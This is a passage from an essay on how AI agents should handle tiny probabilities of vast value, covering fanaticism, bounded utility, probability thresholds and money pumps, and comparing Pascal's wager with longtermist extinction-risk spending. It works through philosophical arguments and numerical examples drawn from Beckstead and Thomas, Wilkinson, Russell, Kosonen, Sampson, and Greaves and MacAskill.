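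Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the third option, intransitive preferences, to others. It looks especially bad for a machine. If the agent prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first to the last, a trader can swap it through the whole series and back to the first ticket, charging a small fee for each exchange, and then repeat the cycle.

### What timidity costs

A timid agent might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas argue against this with a raffle. At first, the agent's ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 people. The first change to the prize makes it save 10,000 people in 99% of winning cases and 999 in the rest. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each further change again multiplies the lives saved by ten in 99% of winning cases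 and saves one fewer person in the other 1%. After a thousand changes, the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid agent has to hold that at least one of these changes did not improve the ticket.

Timidity also makes an agent's choices depend on places it can't affect. If value has a ceiling and distant galaxies have already brought the universe close to it, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, because what happened in other galaxies long ago seems irrelevant to whether poor people here need help.

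Near the ceiling, the agent becomes extremely cautious. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring it very close to the ceiling, and it must choose between two fair coin flips. The first gives it either those ten billion years or an hour of misery. The second gives it either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The extra second of misery can outweigh the extra happy years, in which case the agent prefers the first flip.

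A ceiling on value can even make an agent act on unlikely possibilities. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, people in a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but a conspiracy theory claims the records were forged. If the records are accurate, the world is near its ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, there is plenty of room for improvement. The agent may therefore pass up the benefit to everyone and instead help a few people who would gain only if the theory were true.

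Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that bounded theories combined with an additive view of value recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose an agent can either toss one coin that gives two billion people a 51% chance of all being born into happy lives, or pick half of them at random, so that each has a 50% chance. On the earlier scale, where *n* happy lives score 100 × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/1,000,000,000)), the coin toss is worth about 44 points and the random selection about 63. The agent therefore chooses the random selection, even though it gives each person a lower chance of a happy life.

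### What fanaticism costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can construct a gamble that is better than every prize it could pay. Given any prize *x*₀, fanaticism implies that there is a prize *x*₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting *x*₀ for certain. There is also an *x*₂ so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than *x*₁, and so on. A gamble that pays *x*ₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ includes a 1/4 chance of *x*₂, so it is better than *x*₁, and the same reasoning applies to every other prize. This generalizes the St. Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle in which the prize doubles with each coin flip.

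An adversary could exploit this by charging the agent a fee to hand back its prize and play again, since the agent would prefer a new ticket to any prize it wins, however large. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, with one further assumption, a fanatic prefers any positive probability of such a gamble to any sure finite good. The adversary therefore wouldn't need to own the prizes, as long as the agent couldn't rule out its claim to offer them.

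Ord thinks decision theorists have been too quick to bound utility in response to gambles like this. He objects that a bound also changes how an agent ranks ordinary finite options. His hyperreal sums instead give many of these gambles precise infinite values, so an agent can distinguish a St. Petersburg gamble from a 50% chance of one. But a precise infinite value is still greater than any finite prize, so his method wouldn't stop the agent from paying for new tickets.

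Beckstead and Thomas also imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff, and must choose between building a utopia and spending their resources searching for one. Fanatics would probably keep searching for the infinite payoff, growing more confident that they will fail but never completely certain.

An agent that rejects fanaticism may still have to act fanatically if it is uncertain about values, as with the earlier agent that was 99% confident in a bounded scale. That result depended on an exchange rate between the two scales, but Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without fixing one. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, that each theory it finds possible ranks options by expected utility, and that the agent prefers an option whenever it is better according to one theory and worse according to none. A theorem by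 the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. The agent's utility function therefore has no upper limit if any of the theories' functions has none.

### Wilkinson's defense

Wilkinson's leading example is secular. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful minds run on exotic matter in the far future. Most people would buy the bednets, even if they usually maximize expected value.

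Wilkinson gives little weight to this intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He then argues for fanaticism from principles weaker than expected value maximization.

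He begins with a chain of trades like the devil's, which relies on transitivity and a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs. Under this principle, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some fixed small percentage cut in its probability. He concedes that a reader may find it easier to reject Minimal Tradeoffs than to accept fanaticism.

His next premise is Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, this should remain true when you multiply all the payoffs in both by the same number. Take an agent that won't give up 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. Either there is some smaller number of lives it *would* give up at those odds, or there isn't:

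- Say it would give up one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving *V*. Multiply everything by 1,000, and it now refuses to give up 1,000 lives for the same chance of saving 1,000 × *V*. This violates Scale Independence.
- Say it would give up nothing at those odds. Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must then be two almost identical probabilities such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small.

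A ceiling on utility leads to the first problem and a probability threshold to the second. Wilkinson considers both worse than fanaticism.

The last two arguments concern ancient history. Under Wilkinson's premise of Background Independence, adding the same known value to every outcome of two options shouldn't change which is better. Without this premise, a choice made today could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Bounded utility violates it for the same reason it makes distant galaxies matter to the choice.

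Accepting Background Independence doesn't end the trouble if the agent is uncertain about the past. Suppose the agent can save one life for certain or take a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a billion, and it refuses the long shot. It is also very unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilization contained, with a spread so wide that extreme values in both directions remain fairly likely. (The figures below use a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually thick tails, with a scale of 1,000 lives.) For any target, one can ask how much each option raises the chance that total value, past and future together, reaches it:

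| Target for total value | Added by saving one life | Added by the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| −2,000 | 0.006 percentage points | 0.015 percentage points |
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.085 |

The long shot is more likely to reach every target. The agent must now prefer it by stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

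But suppose the agent could spend years studying the Indus Valley and learn exactly how much value it contained. Whatever it learned, Background Independence would then require it to refuse the long shot. So the agent must choose the long shot today, knowing that any result of the research would reverse its choice. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism and calls it the Indology Objection.

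### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, accepts that these arguments are instructive but shows that the general principles behind them also count against fanaticism.

The argument from distant galaxies relies on separability, the idea that adding the same distant prospect to two options doesn't change which is better. Russell adapts an earlier proof that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third and so on. Lotteries X and Y also use a bonus coin:

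| Bonus coin, then first heads | Heads, 1st flip | Heads, 2nd flip | Tails, 1st flip | Tails, 2nd flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| W twice | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Overall, X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so it is better than X and, by the same reasoning, better than Y. By separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must then be better than X here and Y there. But the bottom two rows are identical, so the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land.

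The Indology Objection relies on a reflection principle: if X isn't better than Y whatever the answer to some question turns out to be, then X isn't better than Y now. A fanatic violates this principle too. If two independent gambles are each better than any prize they could pay, and the second gamble's prizes are slightly larger, then the second is better by stochastic dominance. But once you learn what the second gamble paid, it is worth only that finite prize, and the first gamble is better than any finite prize. So whatever you learn, the second gamble won't be better than the first, even though it is better now.

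Wilkinson's premises therefore can't all be true. Russell finds that one can still argue for fanaticism from restricted principles, for example by applying separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. He doubts there is a good reason for the restriction, since distant lives seem equally irrelevant whether a gamble has finitely or infinitely many outcomes. A machine that can list only finitely many outcomes will face only finite gambles, so the argument for fanaticism may be harder to dismiss for such a machine.

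Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that no one can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism while also keeping preferences free of cycles, obeying a minimal dominance principle and allowing that any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests a middle position for people who dislike fanaticism, which permits incomplete preferences, so that an agent may rank neither the sure good nor the long shot higher. Such an agent wouldn't be obliged to accept the wager, but its designer would have to specify what it does when it has no preference, such as continuing its present work.

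### Thresholds for small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that one should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting after Bernoulli. With a fixed threshold of one in 1,000, the paperclip maximizer in the earlier example goes back to making paperclips.

Smith argues that agents may ignore small probabilities because nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule of choice must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that an agent may ignore outcomes with probability zero. With a margin of error, the agent may also ignore outcomes with probability below some small ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too, which raises the threshold to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually lets the agent ignore every outcome.

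Smith's preferred version of the proposal does not protect the paperclip maximizer. For a gamble with finitely many outcomes, he would set the threshold below the probability of the least likely one. The agent's table has two columns, with probabilities of 0.05% and 99.95%, so the threshold would be below 0.05% and the infinite reward would stay in the sum. Smith designed the rule mainly for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg gamble.

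Monton argues that we can ignore tiny probabilities because a human life may be too short for the long-run case for expected value to apply. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves but finds it weaker in ethics, where countless agents make separate decisions and some of their long shots will succeed. The same reply would apply to an AI system that runs in many copies or makes millions of decisions. It doesn't support the wager, though, because copies that bet on the same god all win or all lose.

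The effect of a threshold also depends on how the agent divides up outcomes. An agent might give a 0.5% probability to the claim that some god rewards churchgoers with heaven, divided equally among 1,000 versions of the doctrine, so that each version has a probability of 0.0005%. If the agent ignores probabilities below 0.1%, it ignores heaven when it counts the versions separately, but lets heaven's infinite value determine its choice when it counts them together.

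Beckstead and Thomas repair this with what they call tail discounting. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ones at each end, up to the threshold probability, except to break ties. It compares options by the expected value of the remaining outcomes. The 1,000 versions of heaven now rank together at the top, with a combined probability of 0.5%, so the agent counts them however it describes them. But with the threshold at one in 1,000, tail discounting absurdly treats a 0.0999% chance of saving everyone on Earth as no better than a 0.1001% chance of saving one person.

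### Many small risks and a money pump

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs replied to Smith that a rational agent can't neglect probabilities, and Wilkinson counts this among the compelling responses. Suppose an agent that ignores tiny probabilities is considering a plan with 100 steps, each with a one-in-20,000 chance of killing someone. If it judges the steps one at a time, it ignores every risk and completes the plan, although the total risk is about 0.5%. It would have counted that risk if it had judged the plan as a whole. An adversary could therefore get the agent to do something dangerous by dividing the task into steps whose individual risks are small enough to ignore.

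*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that discounting tiny probabilities violates two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence. Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, when what you get otherwise is the same. An agent that violates these axioms is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of offers that leaves it with a needless loss.

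A simple example of such a pump involves an agent that ignores probabilities below one in 1,000. Someone will toss two coins, and if both land heads, the agent receives A, a ticket with a one-in-500 chance of a million paperclips. A trader can replace A with B, a guaranteed 1,000 paperclips.

| | Value before the tosses | Value after two heads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, because the chance of winning is 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 |
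| B | 250 | 1,000 |

Before the tosses, the agent gives the trader 10 paperclips to replace A with B. If both coins land heads, A becomes more valuable than B, so the agent gives the trader another 10 to switch back. It then holds A again, with 20 fewer paperclips. An expected-value maximizer would value A at 500 before the tosses and 2,000 after two heads, so it would prefer A throughout and make neither trade.

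An agent that plans ahead would foresee the second trade, but it can still lose. Suppose the trader will let it choose between A and B for free after two heads. The agent knows it would then choose A, which it currently values at nothing, so it gives up 10 paperclips now for a contract that gives it B, even though it could have had B for free by choosing it later.

A designer could prevent this by making the agent commit to a plan. The agent would then have to take B after two heads, even though it preferred A by then. Kosonen considers several ways of avoiding exploitation and still concludes that the money pump for independence undermines the case for discounting.

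### When the religion is not improbable

The threshold for ignoring small probabilities would have to be higher than 5% to protect an AI that gives God's existence a 5% probability from Pascal's wager. That AI would then also ignore a 4% chance that a bridge it designed would collapse.

The threshold is also a weak defense when the agent's probability for a religion is just below it. If that probability is 0.09%, evidence that is 25% more likely if the religion is true than if it is false raises it to about 0.11%. This crosses the threshold, so the agent goes from ignoring the religion completely to organizing everything around it. One slightly persuasive document from a missionary or an adversary might be enough to cause this, without any promise of a larger heaven.

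Beckstead and Thomas make a related objection about finite stakes. An agent that ignores probabilities below 0.00001, but whose values have no ceiling, will still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, so the threshold would satisfy few people who object to fanaticism.

### Medians and risk weights

An agent could instead choose the option with the best median outcome, which is the outcome it has an even chance of matching or beating. If the probability of Catholicism is below 50%, the median outcome of the missionary campaign is whatever happens if Catholicism is false. The agent therefore builds factories whether that probability is 0.05%, 5% or even 49%.

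The rule ignores dangers just as thoroughly. An agent following it would choose a 51% chance of saving 11 people over saving 10 for certain, even if everyone would die in the other 49% of cases. The agent may also reject a bet offered once but accept a series of the same bet. If a bet costs $1 and pays $100 one time in ten, the median result is losing the dollar, so the agent declines it. Seven such bets together have a 52% chance of at least one win, so the agent accepts the package.

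This second fault suggests a better version of the rule for a machine with many decisions to make, which is to compare whole policies by their median result. Thousands of small independent gambles then average out, and the agent treats them much as an expected-value maximizer would. The wager doesn't average out, because the religion is either true for all the agent's decisions or false for all of them. But the agent would still neglect any single large danger with a probability below 50%, and a religion with a probability above 50% would determine its choices.

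Risk weighting sounds like a milder remedy, but it doesn't block the wager at all. In the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, as Beckstead and Thomas describe it, an agent transforms probabilities with a risk function *r* before multiplying. A chance *p* of a prize *y*, with nothing otherwise, is worth

*r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*)

where *u* is utility. A cautious agent might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². The 0.05% chance of paperclip heaven then counts as 0.000025%. If the reward is finite and a failed campaign leaves no paperclips, it must be 4 million times what the factories would make, up from 2,000 times. But an infinite reward is still infinite.

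Cautious risk weighting also makes threats more effective. If building factories carries a 0.05% chance of hell, this agent gives hell a weight of 1 − 0.9995², or about 0.1%, which is twice its probability. Setting *r*(*p*) to zero for small *p* would make the agent ignore improbable promises, but that turns the theory into another form of probability threshold.

If Catholicism promises an infinite reward and no hell, the rules give the following choices:

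| Rule | Catholicism at 0.05% | At 5% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a ceiling | Convert humanity | Convert humanity | Convert humanity |
| Threshold of one in 1,000 | Factories | Convert humanity | Convert humanity |
| Risk weighting, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Convert humanity | Convert humanity | Convert humanity |
| Best median | Factories | Factories | Convert humanity |

### Which cost to build into a machine

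Designers of AI agents have to choose a response to the paradox even if philosophers leave it unsolved. Intransitive preferences look like the worst choice, because anyone who finds the cycle can drain the agent's resources. Fanaticism keeps the agent's ordinary decisions consistent, but it is nearly as dangerous when adversaries are around, because it gives control to whoever makes the largest promise that the agent can't rule out.

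A probability threshold stops the crudest of these offers. But it fails in the conditions a deployed agent would face, where small risks form long chains and people can choose how to present them. A designer who uses a threshold anyway should at least apply it to whole plans.

A ceiling on utility seems the least bad of these options. The agent still maximizes expected utility, so the money pump above doesn't work on it, and it judges a chain of decisions the same way however an adversary divides it. Most of its strange choices come near the ceiling, where things are already going extremely well. But its choices still depend on distant galaxies, and a ceiling low enough to protect an agent with a 5% credence in God from Pascal's wager also makes it too cautious about curing diseases.

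Russell describes a model that could ease both problems, although he offers it only to show which principles can be true together. It scores nearby value and faraway value on separate bounded scales and adds the two scores, so happy lives in another galaxy don't limit how much improvements here can add. A designer could extend this by giving the afterlife its own scale. If heaven is worth at most 10 points and a failed campaign loses 1 point, the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%, so the agent with a 5% credence builds factories. The designer could still set the maximum for earthly goods as high as they liked.

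The designer would then have decided in advance that heaven is worth at most 10 points, which a believer would call a serious error. The agent would also need to identify which outcomes count as an afterlife. A reward from beings who simulate our world might count as heaven or as an ordinary earthly good, and the agent's choice could depend on which scale it used.

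## Eternal salvation compared with humanity's long-term future

A designer who caps the value of heaven but not of earthly goods needs a reason for treating them differently. People who work to prevent human extinction need a similar reason, because many of them accept that a small chance of protecting an enormous number of future lives can outweigh a certain benefit today. If that argument supports spending money on asteroid detection, it might also support spending it on missionaries, and an AI agent that reasoned this way would have to choose between the two.

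### The value of a small cut in extinction risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live then. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a stronger version, on which effects on the far future matter more than anything else about our most important decisions. The paper's central calculation assumes that 10¹⁴ people have yet to live. Lowering the near-term chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save a million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁶).

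The 10¹⁴ figure assumes 10 billion people per century for 10,000 centuries, all on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlements and conscious digital beings. On that estimate, the same cut in risk is worth 10¹⁶ lives. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2022) estimates that the cut is worth about a billion lives, which implies roughly 10¹⁷ future lives.

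For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill reckoned in 2021 that mosquito nets saved a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimated what $100 would achieve against three extinction risks:

| $100 spent on | Lives, if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
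| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the last column, only AI safety does better than the nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for that row. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

The larger estimates depend on scenarios that may never happen. If a person gives a 0.01% chance to humanity filling the Milky Way, with room for 10³⁶ lives, that scenario adds 10³² expected lives, and the person's other beliefs about the future hardly affect the total. Pascal's mugger also exploited the way a small probability of a huge payoff can dominate an expected value. Tarsney thinks longtermists may have to either rely on factual claims that are reasonable but far from obvious or accept fanaticism.

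The calculation also requires effects that last. Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", which the world is likely to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is one, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Heaven and hell, as most believers describe them, would fit the definition even better.

### Sampson's dilemma

Sampson (2025), in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, argues that secular longtermists have overlooked a risk that meets their own standards. He addresses effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The risk is religious catastrophe, in which trillions of people or more go to hell, or something like it, forever because they rejected the one true God or religion. His argument runs:

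1. Religious catastrophe would be at least as bad as any catastrophe that longtermists try to prevent.
2. It is about as probable as many of those catastrophes, or more so.
3. Longtermists choose what to work on by badness and probability.
4. They must therefore either work against religious catastrophe or also give up every risk whose reduction has a similar or lower expected value, which is most or all of them.

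In support of the first premise, Sampson argues that extinction destroys a finite amount of value, because the universe will eventually run down anyway, while the badness of hell is either infinite or grows forever. He also invites longtermists to compare eternal hell for trillions with each of nuclear war, runaway climate change and killer AI.

For the second premise, he lists estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, including 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in a million for an asteroid or comet. To argue that hell belongs on this list, he cites the standard arguments for God's existence. He adds that at least 57% of people are Christian or Muslim, and that millions have reported religious experiences. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 19% accepted or leaned toward theism, as did about 78% of specialists in philosophy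 of religion. Even if only a third of the theists surveyed believe in hell, he says, they make up about 6% of "the most skeptical people on the planet". He asks in what other context philosophers would treat their arguments as near-certain proof that a widely held philosophical view is false.

The share of people who believe something, which is what these figures measure, isn't the probability that it is true. Cody Fenwick, replying to Sampson on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out another flaw in the 6%. Philosophers may be unusually skeptical on average, but the believers among them could be as credulous as anyone else if the other philosophers raise the average. Another reader of Sampson's summary observed that the philosophical arguments support at most the existence of God, so the step from God to hell rests on what many people happen to believe, which is mainly evidence about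 human psychology.

That reader overstates a good point. Under Bayes' rule, a widespread belief is evidence to the extent that people would be less likely to hold it if it were false. Fenwick gives reasons to think they would hold it anyway, such as that threats of hell are useful for controlling others. He also doubts that the sources agree on the doctrine. Sampson quotes Matthew's passage about the sheep and the goats, but Fenwick thinks the "eternal punishment" there could be death. He doesn't count the Quran as independent evidence because earlier Christian texts influenced it. He thinks hell is less likely than an asteroid catastrophe, which on Sampson's list would put it below one in a million.

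Sampson asks longtermists to pay for missionaries, not to believe, so the old objections to believing for a reward don't apply to his argument. He replies that people who think a good God would not send anyone to hell can't be justifiably certain of it, and that hell could take milder forms, such as eternal disappointment. Even if annihilationists are right that the damned cease to exist, he argues, each of the damned still loses an infinite amount of value.

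He gives the familiar answer to the many-gods objection, that a better chance of infinite bliss beats a worse one. He concludes that longtermists should divide their money among religions in proportion to their probabilities. This doesn't follow, because an expected-value maximizer would spend everything on the best option unless that option had diminishing returns. Splitting in proportion to probability is right if the religions offer equal rewards and each doubling of a religion's budget adds the same number of converts.

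Sampson thinks longtermists can respond consistently to Pascal's mugging in two ways. The first is to ignore vanishingly small probabilities. He denies that the probability of hell is that small, and thinks anyone who ignores it must also ignore nuclear war and pandemics if they are no more probable. The second is to pay the mugger, in which case longtermists should pay the missionaries too.

Ozzie Gooen objected that Sampson's argument stops too early. Anyone can easily invent a religion in which each sin sends an infinite number of people to hell, all of them altered to feel more pain. If the size of the stakes decides which religion to follow, that one should beat Christianity. Gooen is suspicious of an argument that goes one step beyond ordinary reasoning and then stops at a religion its defender already found convenient. An AI agent would have no prior faith to make it stop there.

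### Which differences change the agent's choice

A difference between evangelism and preventing extinction changes their ranking only if it reduces the expected value of missionary work to zero, reverses its sign, or adds a comparable value to preventing extinction. Some differences only multiply the expected value of missionary work by a finite factor, which an unbounded reward can always make up for, so a longtermist can't reject the comparison just by saying that the two differ in many ways.

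The contrast between infinite and finite value cannot justify ignoring hell, because larger stakes are a reason to pay more attention. The contrast may also be less sharp than Sampson assumes. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, points out that any action has some chance of causing infinitely many unpredictable good and bad effects, and argues that these outweigh every finite effect in expectation. If he is right, longtermist expected-value calculations fail in the same way as religious ones. A longtermist who refuses on principle to count infinite value still has to account for religions that promise a very long but finite afterlife.

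The two cases differ more in their evidence. Astronomers can see asteroids, and some have already hit the Earth. The case for AI risk relies more on testimony. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk from human-level machine intelligence was 5%. But researchers can test parts of the argument for AI risk on existing systems, and no living person can test a doctrine of hell. This is a good reason to think hell less probable. Once the agent has lowered its probability for that reason, though, it has fully accounted for the weak evidence. Excluding hell from the calculation altogether because the evidence is poor would also require a probability threshold.

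It is hard to find a probability threshold that excludes religion but not longtermism. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* distinguishes AI risk from arguments that rely on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of influencing the future. An AI catastrophe may well be likely, but on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $10,000 gift to AI safety has only a one-in-10-billion chance of preventing one. If, hypothetically, the same gift to missionaries would convert one person, and the donor gave the religion a 0.05% chance of being true, the gift would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a soul. Even if the donor gave the religion a one-in-a-billion chance, the gift to missionaries would be ten times as likely to succeed as the gift to AI safety.

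A threshold on the probability of the danger, rather than on the donor's chance of averting it, doesn't exclude AI risk. But it is hard to set one that includes asteroid risk and excludes religion. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an undiscovered asteroid over 10 kilometers wide hits the Earth this century at 1 in 150 million, and assume a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity, so the risk of extinction is about 1 in 15 billion. Any threshold low enough to include this risk also includes a religion with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. Sampson's dilemma is therefore a problem for anyone whose only reply is that hell is too unlikely to consider.

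They could accept the second half of the dilemma and neglect both hell and the far future. But Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, warns that rejecting longtermism on moral principle alone, without examining what we can affect, also has troubling implications, since future people may outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1.

Fenwick's best objection, which does not need a threshold, is that a missionary for the wrong faith may do infinite harm, since some religions hold that joining another religion sends a person to hell. Fenwick thinks we often have as much reason to expect harm as benefit. We have no comparable reason to think that tracking asteroids makes them hit us. Extinction work can backfire too, perhaps because AI safety research speeds up AI, but if its good and bad effects nearly cancel, the finite remainder is modest, whereas the remainder for religious stakes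 can still be infinite. This difference is real because it can change the sign of the expected value.

A commenter called JuliaHP suggested that campaigning against hell might also backfire by giving someone the idea of creating one. That could apply to people with advanced technology, but it seems not to apply to a god who already punishes unbelief.

Nobody can observe an extinction that was prevented or a soul that was saved. Astronomers can still check their progress against extinction. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that was tracking over 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometer wide, and astronomers can use ordinary physics to relate that count to the danger. Missionaries can count converts, but they have only doctrine to tell them whether conversion leads to heaven. An inquisitor who thought that torture had a 1% chance of saving a heretic's soul could justify any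 amount of it, and no observation would show him that he was wrong.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that the more uncertain the estimates, the more likely an option looks best because of a mistake in its favor, so speculative projects predictably do worse than their estimates. This is a good argument for buying mosquito nets instead of funding a speculative project with a somewhat higher estimate. But an infinite reward stays infinite even after dividing the estimate by a thousand or a million.

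The two causes also differ in whose cooperation they need. Deflecting an asteroid protects people whatever they believe, while a conversion usually requires the person's consent and, in some doctrines, an act of God that no missionary can bring about. People's reluctance to convert only lowers the chance of success. But if God chooses whom to save without regard to anything people do, missionary work can't change who is saved and is therefore worthless to the agent.

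An agent that simply counts souls might put off spending on conversions, just as Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could save its money until a better opportunity to help the far future appears. Money invested at 5% a year grows more than elevenfold in fifty years, so if the price of a conversion stayed the same, waiting would save eleven times as many people. The agent would accept this trade even though delay seems worse for souls, since tens of millions of people die each year and most doctrines allow no conversion after death. It would count the people saved later the same as those lost in the meantime. For such an agent, waiting is a mistake mainly if humanity might die out first, which longtermists also worry about.

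### Providence and religious longtermists

Many religious people also care about the far future. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, by Cold Button Issues, discusses religion as an older tradition of long-range moral thinking. Believers disagree about whether humans need to prevent extinction.

*Christians and effective altruism* reviews *All the Lives You Can Change*, a book that introduces Christians to effective altruism, and raises a problem for work against human extinction. Christians already believe that history will end and an infinitely good world will follow. If God will not let humanity die out early, such work seems to change nothing. The book's answer is that God may save humanity through the people who do this work. The reviewer replies that the same reasoning would justify any job that makes no difference, because God might have chosen someone for it. The reviewer adds that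 this reasoning would destroy effective altruism's way of comparing causes, and that it would also support evangelism, since God might have chosen a particular missionary as his tool.

Providence could also make work to prevent extinction useful against some risks but not others. In the reviewer's example, God could ensure that no deadly asteroid exists without harming anyone, but might be able to stop an engineered pandemic only by allowing civilization to collapse. Christians would then have a reason to work on pandemics, to avert that collapse, but not on asteroids.

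The review recommends a different Christian longtermism, which would save money to give decades or centuries from now and try to improve humanity's future rather than ensure that it has one. It would also look after the church, one of the longest-lasting human institutions. The book argues that conversion depends more on God than on human effort and is hard to plan. The reviewer doubts that the results of evangelism are harder to measure than those of AI alignment research.

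Riedener defends work to prevent human extinction without adding up future lives. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, Riedener argues that driving ourselves extinct would be a complete failure to fulfill our God-given nature, a radical form of hubris and a loss of cosmological significance. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* describes the power to annihilate humanity as the opposite of God's creation of the world from nothing. A Christian can act on these reasons even while trusting that God will prevent the worst, but an agent that adds up welfare can't, because it counts hubris only through its effects on people.

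Other Christians worry that effective altruism looks for salvation in human progress and a future utopia, as *Effective Altruism and Religion*, edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer, records. One of Sampson's readers embraced a similar idea, citing the Russian thinker Nikolai Fyodorov, who hoped that our descendants would use technology to give their ancestors eternal bliss. If that were possible, preventing extinction would be a way to save souls, including those of people already dead.

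### An agent with a billion dollars

Suppose an AI agent has $1 billion and instructions to maximize human welfare over all time. It gives one religion a 1% chance of being true, after accounting for rival religions. It can fund AI safety work, which on Greaves and MacAskill's figures would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Or it can fund missionaries, who in this example would convert 100,000 people at $10,000 each.

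A hasty calculation counts the earthly lives of future people and the souls of present ones. With 10¹⁴ people still to come, AI safety saves a billion lives in expectation. If an afterlife is worth *L* ordinary lives, the missionaries save the equivalent of 0.01 × 100,000 × *L*, or 1,000*L*, lives. They are the better choice once *L* exceeds a million. If an ordinary life lasts 80 years, that is an afterlife of about 80 million years. With 10²⁴ people to come, the afterlife would have to last about 800 quadrillion years. If it is endless, the missionaries are the better choice for either population.

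If the religion is true, future people would also have souls, so a billion extra people would mean a billion more in heaven or hell. Let heaven be worth the infinite number ω, hell −ω, and never existing 0. Each conversion that moves a person from hell to heaven then gains 2ω, while the value of an extra future person depends on the share of people who go to heaven minus the share who go to hell.

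The table gives the infinite part of each option's value if the religion is true, counting one person in heaven as 1. The agent's 1% credence multiplies both columns equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The assumptions are 10¹⁴ future people, with 60% going to heaven and 40% to hell, except where a row changes them.

| Assumption | AI safety | Missionaries | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
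| 60% go to heaven, 40% to hell | 200 million | 200,000 | AI safety |
| 40% go to heaven, 60% to hell | −200 million | 200,000 | Missionaries |
| 10% go to heaven, the rest cease to exist | 100 million | 100,000 | AI safety |
| God would prevent extinction anyway | 0 | 200,000 | Missionaries |
| God alone decides who goes to heaven | 200 million | 0 | AI safety |
| Humanity lasts only 500 more years on average | 100,000 | 200,000 | Missionaries |
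| Missionaries also move one future person in 100,000 from hell to heaven | 200 million | about 2 billion | Missionaries |

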